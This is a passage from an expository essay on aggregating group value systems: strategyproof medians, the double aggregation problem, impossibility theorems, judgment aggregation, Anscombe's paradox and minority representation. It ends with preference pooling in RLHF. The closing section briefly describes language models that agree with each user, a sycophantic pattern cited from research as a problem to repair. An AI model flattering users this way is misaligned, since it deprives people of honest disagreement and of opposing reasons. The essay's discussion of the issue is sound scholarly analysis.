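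*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) proves a general result about this. It considers a scientific conference where reviewers score papers on criteria such as originality and technical quality and also give an overall recommendation. Reviewers differ in how they map criteria scores to recommendations, and the aim is to find one mapping for the whole community. The measure studied, L(p,q), first combines the gaps between the consensus and each reviewer's recommendations, using the parameter p, and then combines the reviewers' totals, using the parameter q. When everyone has equal influence, the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues is the case where p equals q.

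Noothigattu and colleagues set three requirements:

- *Consensus*: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the merged recommendation is the same too.
- *Efficiency*: if one paper's recommendations, sorted from high to low, are at least as high at every place as another paper's, then its merged recommendation is at least as high.
- *Strategyproofness*: no reviewer can bring the merged recommendations closer to their own by reporting something false.

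L(p,q) meets all three if and only if p = q = 1, which is the median. The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper, that all reviewers give a paper the same score on each criterion, and that no reviewer recommends a paper less strongly because it scores higher on the criteria.

The median is strategyproof because, if Czechia is below the median, any other report below it changes nothing, and a report above it can only push the median up, away from Czechia's true view. Rules with q above 1 are not strategyproof, as an example with two reviewers and one paper shows. Suppose the reviewers' honest recommendations are 1 and 0, so the consensus is 0.5. If the first reviewer reports 2 instead, the consensus rises to 1, which is what that reviewer wanted. This example covers every rule of Lera-Leri and colleagues except the one at p = 1.

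The other combinations fail in less obvious ways. With q = 1 and p = 2, suppose three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0 and another paper 0, 1 and 0. The first paper has the better set of recommendations, but its merged result is 0.25, lower than the second paper's 0.30. With q = 1 and p = infinity, a paper's merged recommendation can differ from the reviewers' even when they all gave the same one. Noothigattu and colleagues also applied the median rule to 9,197 reviews from a large 2017 artificial intelligence conference. The papers it would have accepted had a 79.2 per cent overlap with those actually accepted.

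For an even number of members, strategyproofness depends on the tie-break. Noothigattu and colleagues take the lower of the two middle reports. Members can manipulate the more familiar tie-break, the midpoint of the two. The friends' weights for power are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the midpoint is 0.35. If Ana reports 0.5 instead of her true weight of 0.4, the midpoint rises to 0.4, the result she wants. With the lower middle report, the consensus stays at 0.3, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

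But the lower middle reports for the three values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to only 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 would fix the sum, but then a report about one value would change the final weights of all the others, and the argument for honesty, which takes one value at a time, would no longer hold. Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan solve this problem in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), where the shares are parts of a public budget. For a group of n members, their moving-phantom rules add n + 1 invented reports, called phantoms, to the real reports on each value. The phantoms are in the same positions for every value, and they move up from 0 until the medians, each taken over the real reports and phantoms for one value, sum to 1.

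One of these rules, the independent markets mechanism, keeps the phantoms evenly spaced. For the four friends, they stop at 0, 0.175, 0.35, 0.525 and 0.7. Combined with the friends' weights for power, this gives 0, 0.175, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.525 and 0.7, and the median is 0.35. The medians for tradition and safety are 0.3 and 0.35, so the three sum to 1. If Carla again claims 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the result doesn't change. Freeman and colleagues prove that no member can gain by lying under any moving-phantom rule, as long as members want the sum of the gaps between the result and their own weights to be small.

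The rules differ in how they treat minorities. One minimises the sum of all members' gaps, which corresponds to p = 1 with the weights constrained to sum to 1. If three of four members put all their weight on safety and the fourth puts it all on power, this rule gives safety the whole weight, while the independent markets mechanism gives safety 0.75 and power 0.25. A group can therefore give minorities some protection without giving members a reason to misreport their values, which no choice of p above 1 allows.

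These guarantees cover members who want the consensus to resemble their own value system. Most people probably care more about which option wins. Ben wants to share a car, but his honest score for the private car on power is 6. If he reports 1 instead, the private car's median score for power falls from 4 to 1.5 when the friends use midpoints, and from 2 to 1 when they use the lower middle report. This moves the consensus further from Ben's own view about power, but it puts sharing further ahead.

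## How averaging weights and scores separately can overturn a unanimous preference

Averaging members' weights and scores separately can produce a choice that nobody wants, even when every member reports honestly. Suppose two people score options A and B from 0 to 10 on each of two values.

| | Weights | Scores, A | Scores, B | Totals, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 8, 0 | 5, 5 | 7.2 to 5 |
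| Person 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 8 | 5, 5 | 7.2 to 5 |
| Averages | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 4 to 5 |

Both people prefer A by a wide margin, but the averages favour B. This violates the unanimity condition, also called the Pareto condition, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. The violation comes from averaging the weights and scores separately before multiplying them. This can be called the double aggregation problem.

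Each person gives A a high score on the value they care about most. The averages keep the typical weight and the typical score but lose the connection between them. The size of the loss is the covariance of weights and scores, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across members:

average of members' totals = total from the averages + sum over values of the covariance

On the first value, one person's weight is 0.4 above the average and their score for A is 4 above the average, while the other person's are below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The second value adds another 1.6. Adding this 3.2 to the 4 that A gets from separate averaging gives 7.2, the average of the two people's own totals for A. For B the covariance is zero, because both people give it the same scores.

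Averaging therefore can't overturn a unanimous preference if all members share the same scores or the same weights. Even when they differ on both, averaging often preserves the preference. For example, Ben, Carla and David all prefer car sharing to the private car, and car sharing also wins by 5.31 to 2.40 when their weights and scores are averaged.

Changing p doesn't remove the problem. In an example with three people and three values, each person puts a weight of 0.8 on a different value and 0.1 on each of the others. Each scores A at 8 on the value they weight most and 0 on the others, and scores B at 5 on all three. Everyone therefore prefers A, with a weighted score of 6.4 against 5 for B. But on every value, the consensus score for A is 0 by the median, about 2.7 by the mean and 4 by the midrange, while B's is always 5, so B wins at every p.

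Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis on merging value systems, objects to merging weights and scores separately and proposes that everyone use one table of scores. The group must first agree on that table, but at p = 2 the average weights then give each option exactly the average of the members' totals, so any unanimous preference survives.

### Earlier results on beliefs and values

Decision theorists had already found this problem in groups whose members disagree about what will happen. In the standard theory, a person calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the probability of each state of the world by the utility of the outcome in that state, then adding the products. This is a weighted sum, with states in place of values, probabilities in place of weights and utilities in place of scores.

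Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, gives an example adapted from Howard Raiffa. Alice gives one of two states a probability of 0.2, Bob gives it 0.7, and they also disagree about the utilities. Alice prefers option y to option x by 5 to 4.4, and Bob prefers it by 6.9 to 4.1. But if their probabilities and utilities are averaged separately, x wins by 6 to 4.45.

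Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed that a cleverer average would not help. They assume that the group, like its members, maximises expected utility, and they set four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
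- The procedure for merging beliefs respects unanimity.
- The whole procedure guarantees Pareto optimality, so the group never picks an option when another would be better in every member's view.

Only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs, in which one member's probabilities always become the group's, satisfies all four.

Much of this carries over to value systems. Suppose each member has a fixed share of influence over the group's scores, and the group's weights depend only on the members' weights. If the group's weights differ from Carla's, she can have scores that put A slightly ahead under her own weights but B well ahead under the group's. If everyone else scores A very slightly above B on every value, every member prefers A, but Carla's scores make the group prefer B. To rule this out, the group's weights must equal those of every member whose scores count. If all the members have different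 weights, only one member's scores can count, and that member is a dictator.

This argument allows members to hold any scores, so it doesn't show that reversals are common in real data. The match with beliefs and values is also only formal. Weights take the place of probabilities in the arithmetic, but they represent what people care about, while the scores may represent what people believe.

Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) dropped the requirement that the group merge beliefs and values separately. The group and every member must satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, which imply that each has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. The theorem also requires some minimal agreement among the members, and that either their probabilities or their utilities be independent, so that no member's are a mixture of the others'. If the group has to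 respect unanimous strict preferences, one member's probabilities or utilities must become the group's. If it also has to respect preferences that some members share while the rest are indifferent, generally no group preference meets all these conditions.

This theorem doesn't apply to weights and scores, because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, whereas an option can have any score on any value. A group that considers weights and scores together can therefore always find a value system that respects unanimity. In the opening example, it could score A at 7.2 on both values and B at 5 on both, so that A wins under any weights. But this table no longer shows that each person likes A for its performance on one value and thinks it useless on the other.

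Another option is to weaken the unanimity requirement. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) keeps only a minimal Pareto condition and requires the group to revise its beliefs rationally as evidence arrives. The only continuous rules that meet both conditions combine utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. If the two people in the opening example merged their weights by geometric means, they would again get 0.5 and 0.5, and B would still win.

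### Merging the reasons or merging the conclusions

Courts with several judges face a similar choice. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, describes a case in which the plaintiff should win only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge believes there was a contract but no breach. Another believes there was no contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached one. The third believes there was both a contract and a breach. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on each question and applies the law to the answers. The plaintiff then wins, because two of the three judges answer yes to each question. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote on the verdict itself, and the defendant wins two to one.

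The general problem is known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a theorem about it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They consider groups that have to judge at least two propositions and their conjunction, such as "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was both". No procedure can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of consistent individual judgements
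- treat all members alike
- settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' judgements on that proposition
- always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

Merging weights and scores is premise-based, and merging totals or rankings is conclusion-based. In the contract case, the premise-based result contradicts the verdicts of two of the three judges, but with one more premise it can contradict all three. Suppose the plaintiff must also prove damage, and each judge accepts a different two of the three elements. All three judges would rule for the defendant because each rejects one element, but a premise-based court rules for the plaintiff because two judges accept each element.

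The case for deciding by premises is stronger in a court than in most groups. A court has to give reasons, and its reasons guide later cases. The law also sets how judges combine the premises, whereas members of a group use their own weights. And the question of whether the parties made a contract has a correct answer, so a vote on it pools evidence.

Scores resemble a judge's findings when they are factual estimates. Drivers who disagree about the risk of accidents on a road, for example, can sensibly average their estimates. Scores that record what each person means by a value are different, because there is no common quantity to estimate. When a score combines both, a group can separate them and merge only the factual estimates. In the dispute over guns, members could pool their evidence about violent deaths and still keep their own views of what security means.

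Users of the analytic hierarchy process have had a similar dispute. Thomas Saaty developed this method in the 1970s. People compare values and options in pairs, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights and then into a final priority for each option. A group can merge its members' comparisons, usually by taking their geometric mean, or it can let each member finish the calculation and then merge the resulting priorities.

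Merging the comparisons can overturn a unanimous preference. Suppose someone thinks the first value is nine times as important as the second, and that A is three times as good as B on the first value and one-fifth as good on the second. A's priority is then 0.69 and B's is 0.31. A colleague who makes the same judgements with the values swapped also prefers A. But if we take the geometric mean of their comparisons, the two values become equally important and A is only 0.77 times as good as B on each, so B comes out ahead, with a priority of 0.56 to A's 0.44.

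R. Ramanathan and L. S. Ganesh raised this objection in *Group Preference Aggregation Methods Employed in AHP* (1994) and favoured merging the priorities. Ernest Forman and Kirti Peniwati replied in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1998) that the right method depends on the group. If members put aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, the group becomes a new individual with its own judgements and need not follow the members' old preferences. If they act as separate individuals, the group should merge their priorities. This reply fits a company's safety committee better than the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, who answered a consultation without agreeing to put their own preferences aside.

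*A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* supports merging conclusions in the setting of expected utility. It assumes that each member follows the standard theory, but not that the group does. Given an independence condition on the group's preferences, an option's value to the group is a weighted average of its expected utilities for the members. Such an average never overturns a unanimous preference. The group still has to decide how much each member's expected utility counts, and the average doesn't provide shared weights or scores to explain the choice.

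### Minimal decision divergence

Abia and colleagues try to keep a shared value system while avoiding decisions that the group's members would oppose. Their principle of minimal decision divergence selects the value system whose ranking of the options is closest to the members' rankings. They leave the measure of closeness open. One choice is Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders.

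In the opening example, a value system that ranks A first is at a Kendall's distance of 0 from both people, and one that ranks B first is at a distance of 1 from each. In larger cases too, if everyone prefers A to B but a proposed ranking puts B above A, swapping them brings the ranking closer to every member. The closest ranking therefore never reverses a unanimous preference, whichever p the group uses to combine the distances, provided that some available value system can produce that ranking.

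Keeping the consensus weights and scores close to each member's own doesn't guarantee that the group will keep a preference all its members share. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say their method implements minimal decision divergence because nobody has to accept a consensus beyond a set distance from their own value system. But their limits apply to weights and scores, and small differences in these can still reverse a close preference. Suppose two people have weights of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), score A at (6, 4) and (4, 6), and both score B at 5.05 on each value. Each prefers A by 5.10 to 5.05, but averaging the weights and scores separately gives A 5 and B 5.05, so the group chooses B. This happens even though neither person is more than 0.05 from any consensus weight or 1 point from any consensus score.

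Abia Alonso works out a version for groups with shared scores. It uses the same parameter p and chooses weights that keep the consensus's total for each option close to each member's total. It gives the same weights as ordinary merging when p = 2, when there are two members, or when there are two values. Otherwise the results can differ sharply.

The thesis illustrates this with three people deciding about commuting by private car. One cares only about individual freedom, one only about the environment and one only about efficient transport. The shared scores for commuting by car are 1 for freedom and −1 for each of the other two values. Merging the weights directly gives each value a third of the weight. Merging by totals at p = 1 uses the median total, −1, which gives freedom no weight. Merging by totals at p = infinity uses the midrange, 0, which gives freedom half the weight.

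The method fits the decision but leaves the reasons behind it uncertain, because different weights can fit equally well. At p = infinity the thesis gives the environment and transport 0.25 each, but weights of 0.5 and 0 would produce the same total. The same problem arises when the thesis applies the method to 36 European countries, with four values and two actions, divorce and parenting by homosexual couples. At p = infinity it reports weights of 0.257 for religiousness, 0.090 for permissiveness, 0.341 for liberalism and 0.312 for conservatism. Weights of 0.354, 0.197, 0.241 and 0.208 give the same totals, 0.219 for divorce and −0.072 for parenting. Liberalism has the largest weight in the first set and religiousness in the second, so the totals for the two actions don't determine which value ranks first.

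Comparing more options would narrow down the weights, but it would also take more work. Six options, as in the energy consultation, have 15 pairs and 720 possible rankings. Twenty options have 190 pairs and more than two quintillion rankings. If each option is a set of projects for a participatory budget, 20 projects make over a million options. Abia and colleagues therefore recommend the principle mainly for decisions with few options, and suggest using a sample when there are many. A sample gives only an approximation, and it doesn't protect unanimous preferences between options left out of the sample.

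### When people agree for opposed reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argues that some unanimous preferences deserve no special respect. This challenges the assumption, made so far, that a reversal is a failure. In the main example, a poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the traditional way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group loves the traditional way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but for opposed reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

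Mongin's argument concerns an observer, such as an international organisation that might pay for the bridge, who has to form a preference on the country's behalf. Mongin claims that the observer needs reasons for preferring the bridge, that a preference is not in itself a reason, and that the observer may draw only on the people's preferences and their reasons for them. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no way to choose between them, so the unanimous preference doesn't settle the matter, though this doesn't mean the observer should oppose the bridge.

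If scores are factual predictions, the two people in the opening example can't both be right about A. If Person 1 is right, A is worth 7.2 to Person 1 but only 0.8 to Person 2, and if Person 2 is right, the figures are reversed. Either way, A averages 4 across the two people, while B gives each of them 5. An outsider who thinks each person equally likely to be right, and counts their interests equally, should choose B. In general, the total from average weights and average scores is what members would get on average if each member were equally likely to have all the facts right.

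If the scores reflect each person's own reading of a concept, both people can be right. A is then worth 7.2 to each of them by their own standards, and choosing B leaves each of them 2.2 points worse off and benefits nobody. With the same numbers, overturning the unanimous preference can therefore be a sensible correction or a mistake, depending on what the scores mean.

Metschl describes two attempts to separate good unanimity from bad. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. They would respect unanimity only between options to whose possible outcomes everyone assigns the same probabilities. They prove that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of the members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted combination of their utilities, so the group has to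 average the two separately. Isaac Levi instead asks whether people would keep their preference if they adopted one another's beliefs. The duellists would not, and neither would the two people in the opening example, since Person 1 would value A at only 0.8 using Person 2's scores.

Agreement about the facts can mislead too. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, an even number. Averaging their estimates would still favor odd, so a group would do better to let its members share their evidence first.

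### When the disagreement is about values

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the bridge is certain to end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the first result and would rather avoid the second, because comfortable people make political demands. The "sentimentalists" want the second and regret the first. Both groups support the bridge because each cares more about the result it wants than the one it doesn't. Mongin concludes that an observer who also supports the bridge must be siding with one group's reasons, since nobody can endorse both.

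The argument for overriding the unanimous preference is weaker here than in the case about facts. Nobody has made a false prediction or will find out later that they should have voted the other way. Levi's test finds no problem, because there are no differing beliefs to exchange. The argument rests on the claim that preferences are not reasons. Mongin defends that claim partly on the grounds that preferences may be mere tastes, or that people may have overlooked some consequences. But the cynics and sentimentalists know all the consequences and have thought about them.

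The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to an ordinary sale. The buyer would like the goods without paying, and the seller would like the money without handing over the goods. They agree to the exchange because the buyer cares more about the goods and the seller cares more about the money. The bridge follows the same pattern, yet few people would deny that an observer has reason to welcome a sale that leaves both sides better off. Mongin could fairly reply that the reason is their gain in welfare, not their shared preference. But a group would still have good grounds to respect unanimity whenever its members are the best judges of their own welfare.

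Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions get their authority from the people. The argument about opposed reasons limits what an observer may infer from people's preferences, but Mongin doesn't intend it to stop the people of L from deciding to build the bridge. Many groups act on decisions that their members support for different reasons. A council or a computer program that merges value systems on residents' behalf is closer to Mongin's observer than to a group deciding for itself.

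Opposed values matter more when a group wants to reuse its merged value system. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and give each consequence a weight of one half. The cynics score the end of tradition at 3 and greater comfort at −1, and the sentimentalists give the opposite scores. Each group's total for the bridge is 1. The averages also give a total of 1, which leads to the right decision, but they score both consequences at 1, as if the country welcomed the end of its traditions. If a later project's only effect was to end the traditional way of life, the country would approve it if it reused these averages, even though half the country would be against it.

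## When a single outcome misrepresents a minority

When members of a group want different options, any single choice disappoints some of them. People who say the choice misrepresents them may mean that the merged value system matches nobody's view, or that it matches only the majority's. They may also accept each decision on its own but object that the same people lose every time. These complaints need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

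### A majority, a minority and a compromise

Suppose ten people agree on every option's scores and differ only in how they weight the two values. Option A scores 10 on the first value and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 10, and C is a compromise that scores 6 on both. The last three columns give each option's weighted total.

| | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six people | 0.9, 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
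| Each of four people | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Mean weights | 0.58, 0.42 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Median weights | 0.9, 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

If the group uses the mean weights, it chooses C. Nobody holds weights close to 0.58 and 0.42, but everyone rates C at 6. If the group uses the median weights instead, it chooses A. Six of the ten people hold exactly those weights, but the other four rate A at 1.

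The mean protects the minority here only because the compromise, C, scores high enough. If C scored 5 on both values, A would win under the mean weights too, by 5.8 to 5. Moving from this weaker compromise to A, six people would each gain 4 points and four people would each lose 4, for a total gain of 24 and a total loss of 16. With the original C, the total gain would be 18 and the total loss 20. The mean counts the minority's losses in full, but a larger group's gains can still outweigh them.

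### Losing every time

If the group makes the same choice ten times, with the weaker compromise among the options, A wins every time, so each of the six ends up with 90 points and each of the four with 10. In a second group that also splits six to four every time, chance decides who is on which side. Each decision still leaves six people at 9 and four at 1, but everyone can expect 58 points over the ten decisions. The average is 58 in both groups, so only a record of who lost each time would show that the first has a permanent minority.

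A common defence of majority rule is that people who lose one vote can win a later one. The four people in the example can't do this as long as their weights stay the same and every decision depends on the same two values. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that members of persistent minorities have less power than other citizens even when all votes count equally, because power also comes from having many people on your side. If so, federalism and other limits on majorities can serve political equality rather than detract from democracy.

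Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, also separates political equality from majority rule, using lottery voting. Everyone votes for their preferred option, and one vote drawn at random decides. Over ten decisions, each of the six could expect 58 points and each of the four 42, and the chance that the four would lose every time is only 0.6 per cent. The average across the group would be 51.6 points, compared with 58 under majority rule. If the original compromise, C, were available, choosing it every time would give all ten people 60 points, more than any of them could expect from the lottery.

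### Anscombe's paradox

A group that decides several questions one at a time can disappoint most of its members. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described this possibility in 1976. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines Anscombe's paradox as a case where more than half the voters each disagree with the majority's decision on more than half the topics. Plus magazine illustrates it with a household of five.

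| | Decorate the house | Tidy the garden | Buy a TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each of two others | No | No | No |
| Result | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 |

Ali, Bob and Carla each lose two votes out of three. The other two people are a minority, but they win every vote because they agree with each other and a different one of the three joins them each time.

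Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox can't occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote. When the paradox occurs, more than half the voters each lose on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all the individual votes are on losing sides and less than three quarters are on winning sides. In the household, the winning sides average 60 per cent. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof that the paradox also can't occur if every two voters disagree on less than about 41 per cent of the issues. Ali and Bob are above that limit, since they disagree on two issues out of three.

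Counting lost votes treats every issue as equally important. If Ali, Bob and Carla each put more than half their weight on the one question they won, all five people would be satisfied on balance. But *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that differences in weights can also make matters worse. When all voters weight the issues alike, there is always a package of decisions that would at least tie in a vote against its exact opposite and that agrees with the issue-by-issue results on more than half the total weight. When the group has even two different sets of weights, every package that would at least tie against its opposite may be very far from the issue-by-issue results.

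### Winning combinations with no supporters

In the household, two people wanted the winning package. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that a winning combination can receive fewer votes than any other. It may even receive none, as in this example from a draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, where voters choose Democrats (D) or Republicans (R) for three offices.

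| | President | Senator | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | D | D | R |
| Voter 2 | D | R | D |
| Voter 3 | R | D | D |
| Winner | D | D | D |

Nobody voted for three Democrats, but every voter got two of the three winners they wanted. Ali, Bob and Carla got only one result out of three, although their household's package had two supporters. The number of people who chose a whole package is therefore a poor guide to how well it serves the group.

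Brams and colleagues studied the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who faced 28 statewide propositions in 1990. None of them voted for the combination that won in the county. Brams and colleagues concede that this is not very surprising, since 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers. The results for three of the propositions, all environmental bond issues, are more troubling. The winning combination was yes, no and yes, which fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen, while 26 per cent had voted yes to all three and 25 per cent no to all three. Most of those voters probably had a general view about environmental spending, and the result followed neither view.

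### Does a consensus have to be somebody's view?

A value system with five weights and thirty scores has far more possible combinations than a ballot, so in most groups no member will hold the consensus exactly. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single consensus "might not be representative of any individual". One way to turn this worry into an objection runs as follows:

1. No member of the group holds the consensus value system.
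2. A value system represents a group only if at least one member holds it.
3. So the consensus does not represent the group.
4. A group should decide only by a value system that represents it.
5. So the group should not decide by the consensus.

The second premise has some merit. The mean weights in the example imply that a point on the first value is worth about 1.4 points on the second, and no member of the group could defend that figure as their own opinion.

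Still, the premise is too strict, because it rules out a consensus that differs only slightly from every member's value system, and too lenient, because it allows a group to copy one eccentric member. A more plausible version would require the consensus to be close to most members' value systems. The mean weights in the example fail this test as well, because on the first value they are 0.32 away from the six and 0.48 away from the four. But the median weights pass it, and a group that uses them chooses A. If the four object to the mean because nobody holds it, they may therefore end up with A, which they rate at 1.

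The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a group can adopt a compromise without claiming that it represents anyone's values. If one friend wants to meet at six and another at eight, they can agree on seven, and nobody would describe that as what they both want. Likewise, all ten people could accept C and say openly that it follows from nobody's weights.

This reply works only if the consensus can guide a decision. The all-zero and all-0.5 tables from the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation couldn't guide one, because they gave every option the same total. The reply is also weaker when a group reuses its consensus for later decisions, as in the bridge example, because the consensus then has to describe the group accurately.

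### When outlying views deserve less influence

Another reply is that some people far from the consensus should have little influence, for example because their recorded views may be false or careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of ratings collected for training language models, and argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many such ratings don't express a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's judgement of whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

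Other views may be sincere but harmful. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to fit AI systems to the preferences of particular cultures. The method deliberately gives less weight to extreme preferences within a minority's data, to keep prejudice from gaining influence in the name of representation. This may disadvantage a minority within the minority, and the paper notes that national averages can hide such groups.

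Being far from the consensus is not in itself a reason to discount someone. If the ten people dropped the 40 per cent of reports furthest from the mean, they would drop the minority's four reports, and A would then win even against the better compromise. Inconsistency is a fairer test, because a person with unusual values can still give the same answer twice, but detecting it requires enough data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, and acknowledges that a two-to-one split might reflect a real difference in values or one person misreading the post.

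### Language models trained on pooled feedback

Developers of language models merge preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If one reward model is fitted to everyone's comparisons, it represents a single user, whom *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls "mythical".

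Gölz and colleagues ask whether training for this mythical user serves real users well even on average. It might not, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. In the simplest version of their model, RLHF works like the Borda rule, which ranks options by the share of comparisons they win. Suppose the ten people in the example compare every pair of options and always choose the one they rate higher. A wins 12 of its 20 comparisons, C wins 10 and B wins 8. If C scored 8 on both values, everyone would rate it 8 and A's average rating would stay at 5.8, but the counts would be the same and A would still rank first.

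The paper measures such losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average that a method achieves. Distortion depends on β, which sets how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. For RLHF, it is at least roughly β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion to about β/2, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion when each user supplies one comparison. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how badly any existing model serves its users.

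Small mismatches can also add up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, and notes that a user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If each of those three splits were 60 to 40 and independent of the others, a model that followed the majority on each would fully suit only 22 per cent of users, and 6 per cent would be in the minority on all three.

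Direct tests of how pooling preferences affects minorities are still weak. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted the preferences of the best-served group with 56.2 per cent accuracy and those of the other two with about 40 and 41 per cent. Using a separate reward model for each group raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent. But the paper's "majority" was no larger than either minority, and the single model's overall accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

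MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains for whichever group is served worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) finds that this method performs poorly when that group is a minority, probably because a small group supplies few comparisons to learn from. The paper's alternative also learns from what the groups have in common.

Sometimes a minority's preference is lost before any merging takes place, because it never enters the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. The values expressed in the models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. When a model produced four answers for people to choose from, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one that reflected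 traditional values. Someone who wants religious comfort after a loss can't express that preference if all four answers are secular. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent.

How developers handle disagreement among raters also affects how a model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts, then trained models on the ratings in several ways. Using every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and taking the majority's rating by 0.158. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, though this also left less data to train on. Majority voting therefore lost useful information that averaging mostly kept. But lower toxicity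 doesn't show that minorities were better represented, since raters disagreed about how toxic the same answers were.

Choosing one best answer can discard even answers that most people accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Malaysia in which 20 people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two people accepted more than one of the answers. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. However, the percentage is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would have shown the same pattern.

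*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether unrepresentative feedback is a fault depends on the raters' role. If raters merely extend the designers' judgement, they don't need to resemble the public. If they supply evidence, variety is useful insofar as it provides facts the designers lack. If they have their own authority, like a small legislature, fairness requires them to represent the community. Another possibility is to match the spread of a population's views instead of aiming for one answer, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried this.

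### Making disagreement visible

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that representing many views across all of a model's answers is not enough. If a model agrees with each user, its answers may look diverse overall even though no user meets a different opinion. They ask models to do three things in a conversation: say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between values, and change position only in response to reasons. Their Pluralistic Repair Score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies the ratings for all three, so failing at any one gives a score of 0.

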